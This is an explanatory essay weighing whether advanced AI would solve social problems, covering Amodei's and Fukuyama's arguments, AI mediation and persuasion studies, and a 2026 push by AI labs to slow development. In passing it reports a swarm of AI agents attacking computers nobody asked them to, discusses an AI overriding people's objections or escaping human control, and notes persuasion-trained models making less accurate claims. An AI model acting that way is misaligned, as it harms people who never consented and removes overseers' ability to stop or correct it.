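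Incentives also affect which agents people keep using. Within any group of six, the agent that contributes least earns the most, because all six face the same risk of disaster. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied whoever earned more, the model that contributed least therefore spread, and the group met its target less often. When they instead simulated 30 agents that met in random groups of six, the model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk, because free riders often ended up in groups that failed.

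## The argument that advanced AI would solve social problems

People who expect advanced AI to be a great benefactor often go straight from its intelligence to its good effects. Written out, the argument has four premises:

- AI will far exceed human intelligence.
- Social problems persist largely for want of intelligence.
- People and institutions will adopt the solutions that AI finds.
- AI will serve the common good, and not just its owners' interests or aims of its own.

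If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The milder conclusion that AI will help with many problems could still be true even if, say, institutions adopted only half of the solutions.

Studies of people can help us understand why problems persist and whether institutions adopt solutions, but not whether AI will far exceed human intelligence. Many cities, for example, lack clean water although engineers know how to supply it. The studies also give us reason to ask separately whether a more intelligent AI would serve the common good. Higher scorers in the Warwick experiments did not seem kinder, and more intelligent people favoured their own side about as much as anyone. An AI agent's goals probably depend more on its training and prompts than on its ability.

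### Amodei's forecast for each field

In his 2024 essay, Amodei assumed that AI would far exceed human intelligence and asked what would happen in the 5–10 years after it did. He defined "powerful AI" as a model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His answers vary considerably by field.

He is most confident about biology. He estimates that major discoveries such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines, which occur about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He therefore expects 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years. He bases the tenfold figure on his experience as a biologist, not on a measurement.

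Clinical trials can limit how much time AI saves in developing medicines, as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows. Moderna designed the vaccine within about two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Designing it faster with AI could have saved two days at most. But AI could also save time by designing drugs that are more likely to succeed in trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If three in ten succeeded, companies would need to test about three drugs for each approval instead of ten.

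Amodei is hopeful about poor countries but says he is less confident, because people constrain economies in many ways, including through corruption. He thinks about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years. In his "dream scenario," developing economies grow 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 a person, to China's present level in 5–10 years. At 20% growth, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, while China's level is about $13,000. So even the dream scenario would take the full ten years, and longer after accounting for population growth of around 2.5% a year.

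Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to help democracy and peace in the way he expects it to help health. Conflict has opposing sides, and AI can assist all of them. It may favour dictators, who could use it for propaganda and surveillance. He thinks AI might favour democracy if a coalition of democracies first gained a clear lead in it. He also suggests it could help dissidents organise and make courts more impartial. These hopes depend on what people do with AI and do not follow from its intelligence.

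Amodei's doubts about institutions were more prominent in 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* called it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems were mature enough to handle the power of advanced AI. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

In September, Amodei (2026) still said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years and even bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". But he now wanted companies to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. His 2024 plan for a democratic coalition had included scaling up AI quickly. He tried to reconcile the two positions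 by proposing to keep advanced chips from China, so that democracies could slow down without losing their lead.

### Fukuyama's case against intelligence as the limit

Fukuyama rejects the premise that problems persist because people lack intelligence. He makes this argument about economic growth as well as the city water system. Some people expect AI to raise growth in advanced economies to 10–20% a year, when 2–3% is considered substantial today. Fukuyama replies that humanity already has more cognitive ability than ever before, so a lack of it can't be the binding constraint.

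The world can have more intelligence than ever and still need more of it to solve social problems. It also has more doctors than ever, yet many villages still need a doctor above all else. Showing that intelligence isn't the constraint would require evidence that adding more would have little effect.

His argument about physical things is better. Designers build something, watch it fail and change it, and he thinks no amount of superintelligence could replace this process by simulating how materials behave. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because car makers already run many crash tests on computers before they crash a real car. But designers would still have to wait for some physical tests, as with drug trials.

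Fukuyama also thinks fast growth would exhaust land, water and energy. At 10% a year, an economy becomes 17 times as large in 30 years. Keeping total resource use constant would require cutting the amount used per dollar of output by about 9% every year. Some products have become much more efficient (an LED lamp uses at least 75% less electricity than an incandescent bulb), but it would be very hard to sustain that pace across a whole economy for three decades.

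Fukuyama accepts that AI will bring "huge productivity gains", and Amodei accepts that institutions will hold AI back. They disagree mainly about whether AI can find ways around political obstacles, and neither offers much evidence about politics in particular.

### Why gifted people are a poor guide to AI

Chollet argued that because people with very high IQs have had limited achievements, a superhuman AI would also achieve less than people expect. In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky objected that all human brains have much the same design, and that Einstein's was not 100 times as large or 10,000 times as fast as other people's. He added that Chollet's reasoning could lead someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees to conclude that no human could walk on the Moon.

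Yudkowsky's other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. No human could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone and then beaten the best players, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed those players after three days.

He is right that differences among people set no upper limit on AI. But this weakens the optimist's case, because studies of gifted children then can't show how much good a far more intelligent machine would do. Go is also unusually easy to practise, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in those three days, but no government can try millions of pension reforms and compare the results.

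The comparison with chimpanzees is more relevant to institutions. Humans cooperate in much larger groups than chimpanzees do, probably in part because we are more intelligent. But our species is about 300,000 years old and the first cities are only about 6,000 years old, so intelligence did not produce complex institutions quickly. An AI might be much faster because it could start from everything people have written. Yudkowsky was arguing that AI could be extremely powerful, but he was not arguing that it would be kind. Chimpanzees gained nothing from human intelligence and are now endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests.

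He also thought intelligent agents would find ways around many bottlenecks, as farmers did when they kept the world economy from running out of wheat. But he expected bottlenecks to remain, and guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains 1,000-fold might make progress only 50 times as fast.

### Copies, speed, cost and shared knowledge

AI differs from a gifted person in other ways than being more intelligent. Some of these differences help people agree on a solution as well as find one, but most help more with finding it:

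| Advantage of AI | Effect on discovery | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies | They can test many ideas at once | Small, because copies have no votes |
| Speed | Thinking takes less time | Drafts arrive sooner, but people still need time to consult and decide |
| Low cost | More problems get expert attention | People who could never afford an adviser get one, though so do their opponents |
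| Shared knowledge | What one copy learns, all can use | Large if rival sides trust the same AI with their real positions |

Advanced AI could greatly increase the pace of discovery. A million copies of an AI system working at ten times human speed could do as much thinking as ten million people, compared with about nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. The gain would be smaller if the copies had the same blind spots.

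AI's speed would help much less with a negotiation. Suppose a treaty takes ten rounds, each with one week of drafting and eight weeks in which governments consult ministers, companies and voters, for a total of 90 weeks. An AI that drafted instantly would cut the total to 80 weeks.

Of advanced AI's advantages, its low cost may help people reach agreement the most. Cheap legal advice from AI would add little for a mining company with 50 lawyers, but it could help villagers who have none a lot. If the villagers understood a contract as well as the company did, they would be more likely to get fair terms, and both sides might reach a deal that lasted.

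Yudkowsky thinks machines could also combine their thinking better than people do. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people in a game over the internet, even though they discussed their moves in a forum with help from four chess masters. People share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while copies of an AI might share them much faster. But everyone on the losing team wanted the same result, so the example shows how hard it is for people to think together even when they disagree only about the best move.

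### The problem of consent

Even an excellent plan for clean water may need the agreement of people who don't want it. An AI can respect or override the laws and choices that block the plan, but each course weakens the claim that the AI would be both decisive and beneficial.

Amodei says that an aligned AI, meaning one with the aims its makers intended, would not want to break laws or harm people to achieve its goals. He doesn't think it is right to coerce people who refuse AI's benefits, and he wants poor countries to decide for themselves whether to follow its economic advice. An AI that respects these limits faces many of the same constraints as people do. If the water workers' union has a legal right to refuse new contracts, the AI has to persuade the union, pay it or wait.

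An AI that overrode these objections might lay the pipes sooner, but it would no longer be clear that it was helping the residents. They would have to trust its judgement of what was good for them, and they would have no way to stop it if it was wrong. Objections can also contain information. When officials in Bali overrode the farmers' planting schedules, the farmers lost the pest control that the schedules had provided.

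Societies already override some objections legitimately, so the choice isn't always so stark. A parliament can tax people who voted against the tax, and police can arrest armed gangs. An elected government could use AI to plan a campaign against the water mafias without violating anyone's rights. But the human constraint would remain within the government, which would have to want the campaign and would need honest police.

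Persuasion is harder to classify. If an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, people would still consent, but their consent would protect them much less.

### Cheaper technology and compensation for losers

Optimists reply that AI could often remove the conflict. Amodei expects better clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat to make preventing climate change much cheaper, so that many of the objections no longer apply. People will fight over who pays the difference if clean power costs more than coal, but even a company that cares only about profit will buy it if it costs less.

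Cheaper technology has already begun to reduce the number of people who must make sacrifices to address climate change. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Texas has no carbon price, and its leaders have often opposed climate policies, but it generates more wind power than any other American state and has become one of the largest producers of solar power. Federal tax credits helped, so politics still mattered. Cheaper technology also rarely eliminates sacrifice entirely, and coal miners still lose out.

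Amodei points out that people usually adopt a new technology eventually when each person can decide alone, as they did with mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa. The technologies that people hold back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective decisions. This suggests that AI could help without winning any arguments, by turning a collective decision into an individual one. For example, a cheap, reliable household water filter would need no new pipes, taxes or permission from the water authority. But a household can't adopt an honest court or a border treaty on its own, and an invention can't satisfy two groups that each want to govern the same city.

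Faster growth could also pay for compensating the people a reform hurts. Suppose a reform doubles national income but destroys an industry whose workers earned 5% of the old total. The government could replace all of their lost income with 2.5% of the new total, but it would still have to decide to do so.

Governments often compensate people very little for lost income. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American areas where factories faced new competition from China. In the more exposed areas, income fell by about $549 a year per adult compared with less exposed areas, while government benefits rose by only about $58 per person.

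AI could make promises of compensation harder to enforce. Workers can threaten to strike if a government or an employer breaks its word, but the threat is worthless if machines can do their jobs. One remedy is to give people a share of the wealth in advance. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Although the payment is very popular, the governor cut it by about half in 2016 to help close a budget gap.

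### AI that helps people find terms

The most direct reply is that AI can help people reach agreement. In 2024, Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They worked with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in small groups that discussed public questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each member first wrote an opinion. One language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picked the statement with the best predicted support. Members criticised it, and the system wrote a new version.

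Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' opinions also tended to move closer together during the process. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results. The human mediators were fellow participants who could earn a bonus for writing popular statements, not professionals, so 56% is a modest advantage over amateurs. Agreeing with a statement also required no sacrifice, since nobody had to pay a tax or give up a job because of what the group decided.

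A later test involved people with much more at stake. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models and online discussions to look for common ground among about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side accepted. This is impressive, but the participants already worked for peace, and none could commit a government or an army. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much an ordinary facilitator would have achieved.

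Mediation is also harder when each side keeps its real limits secret. Suppose a factory would pay up to $60,000 for permission to run at night, and its neighbours would accept anything above $40,000. Both gain from any price in between. An AI that knew these figures could propose $50,000. But the factory might claim it can pay only $45,000, to get a lower price, and the neighbours might claim they need $55,000. The AI would then conclude that no deal was possible.

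In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analysed bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when it isn't certain in advance that a sale would benefit both. They proved that if both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever both would gain from it. The theorem holds however intelligent the mediator is. An AI could get around it only if the conditions changed, for example if both sides let it inspect their accounts.

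### AI that persuades for any side

The skills that make a good mediator, such as understanding what people care about and finding the right words, are also useful for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

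Persuasion can correct mistakes. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which responded to each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An AI that could do the same for false beliefs about a carbon rebate might have helped save Canada's fuel charge.

A more persuasive AI model isn't necessarily more accurate. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

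If every side had an equally good AI, their efforts to persuade people might partly cancel out, but whoever could reach more people would still have an advantage. Suppose each side's AI wins over 2 of every 100 people it talks to, and opponents of a reform reach five million voters while its supporters reach one million. The opponents gain a net 80,000 votes, regardless of who is right. Mediators and persuaders can use the same model with different instructions and different funders, so better AI does not by itself make agreement more likely.

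### The developers' own attempt to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, the companies building the most capable AI had a coordination problem of their own. Several of their leaders said the industry should slow down, but a company that slows alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two competing companies.

| The company's choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
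|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If racing against a slower rival is worth 3, each company prefers to slow down if it is sure the other will too. Outside inspectors could then solve most of the problem by confirming what each company is doing. If racing against a slower rival is worth 5, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors would then help only if a company caught racing while its rival slowed down faced a penalty of more than 1. The usual threat of retaliation in later rounds may not work, because a company that cheats might gain a lead that nobody can reverse.

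*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments try to coordinate with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

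Agreeing on the details has been harder. Elon Musk supported the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about one of Amodei's main worries, which is AI speeding up the development of its successors inside the labs.

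Competition law was another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted a US waiver so that the companies could coordinate. The rule usually protects customers, which is a good reason not to suspend it lightly.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also profit from the slowdown, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive matters more.

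Governments had their own interests. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries later agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not require either of them to slow down.

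By early December the companies had taken some steps on their own. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from the evaluator METR had been working at Anthropic with employee-like access since mid-October. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". It also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Evaluators in every company could help a lot if that uncertainty is the main obstacle, but they will not be enough if the main obstacle is the competitive cost.

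Both companies published new proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the overall pace. The speed limit would make a company wait before it used a much more capable new model to build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports a proposed initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. One would expect the proposed legal wait to be longer if a company can be more cautious when its rivals must follow the same rule.

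Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He thinks self-regulation is insufficient because one careless company could endanger everyone. Even if six companies each had a 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 53%.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman had earlier named intelligence as one of the two fundamental limits on human progress. He now wanted to restrict how fast its supply grew, because even an AI with good aims might escape human control. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The companies would need to agree on a test, since scores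 on different texts are not comparable. They would also have to choose the thresholds, for which Amodei's proposal gives no figures.

Critics thought these plans were too weak. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Anthropic says it is leading a "race to the top" in safety. Mowshowitz replied that the company also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still inadequate (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

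This episode is an imperfect counterexample to the strong claim about intelligence. Less than three months had passed since the first essay, and well-informed people still disagreed about whether a slowdown was the right remedy. The companies also moved much faster than most governments have on carbon pricing. But they had very able staff and the best AI in the world, and they mainly lacked a way to bind one another, which only a government could supply. According to Punto Informatico, a law is more likely under the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.
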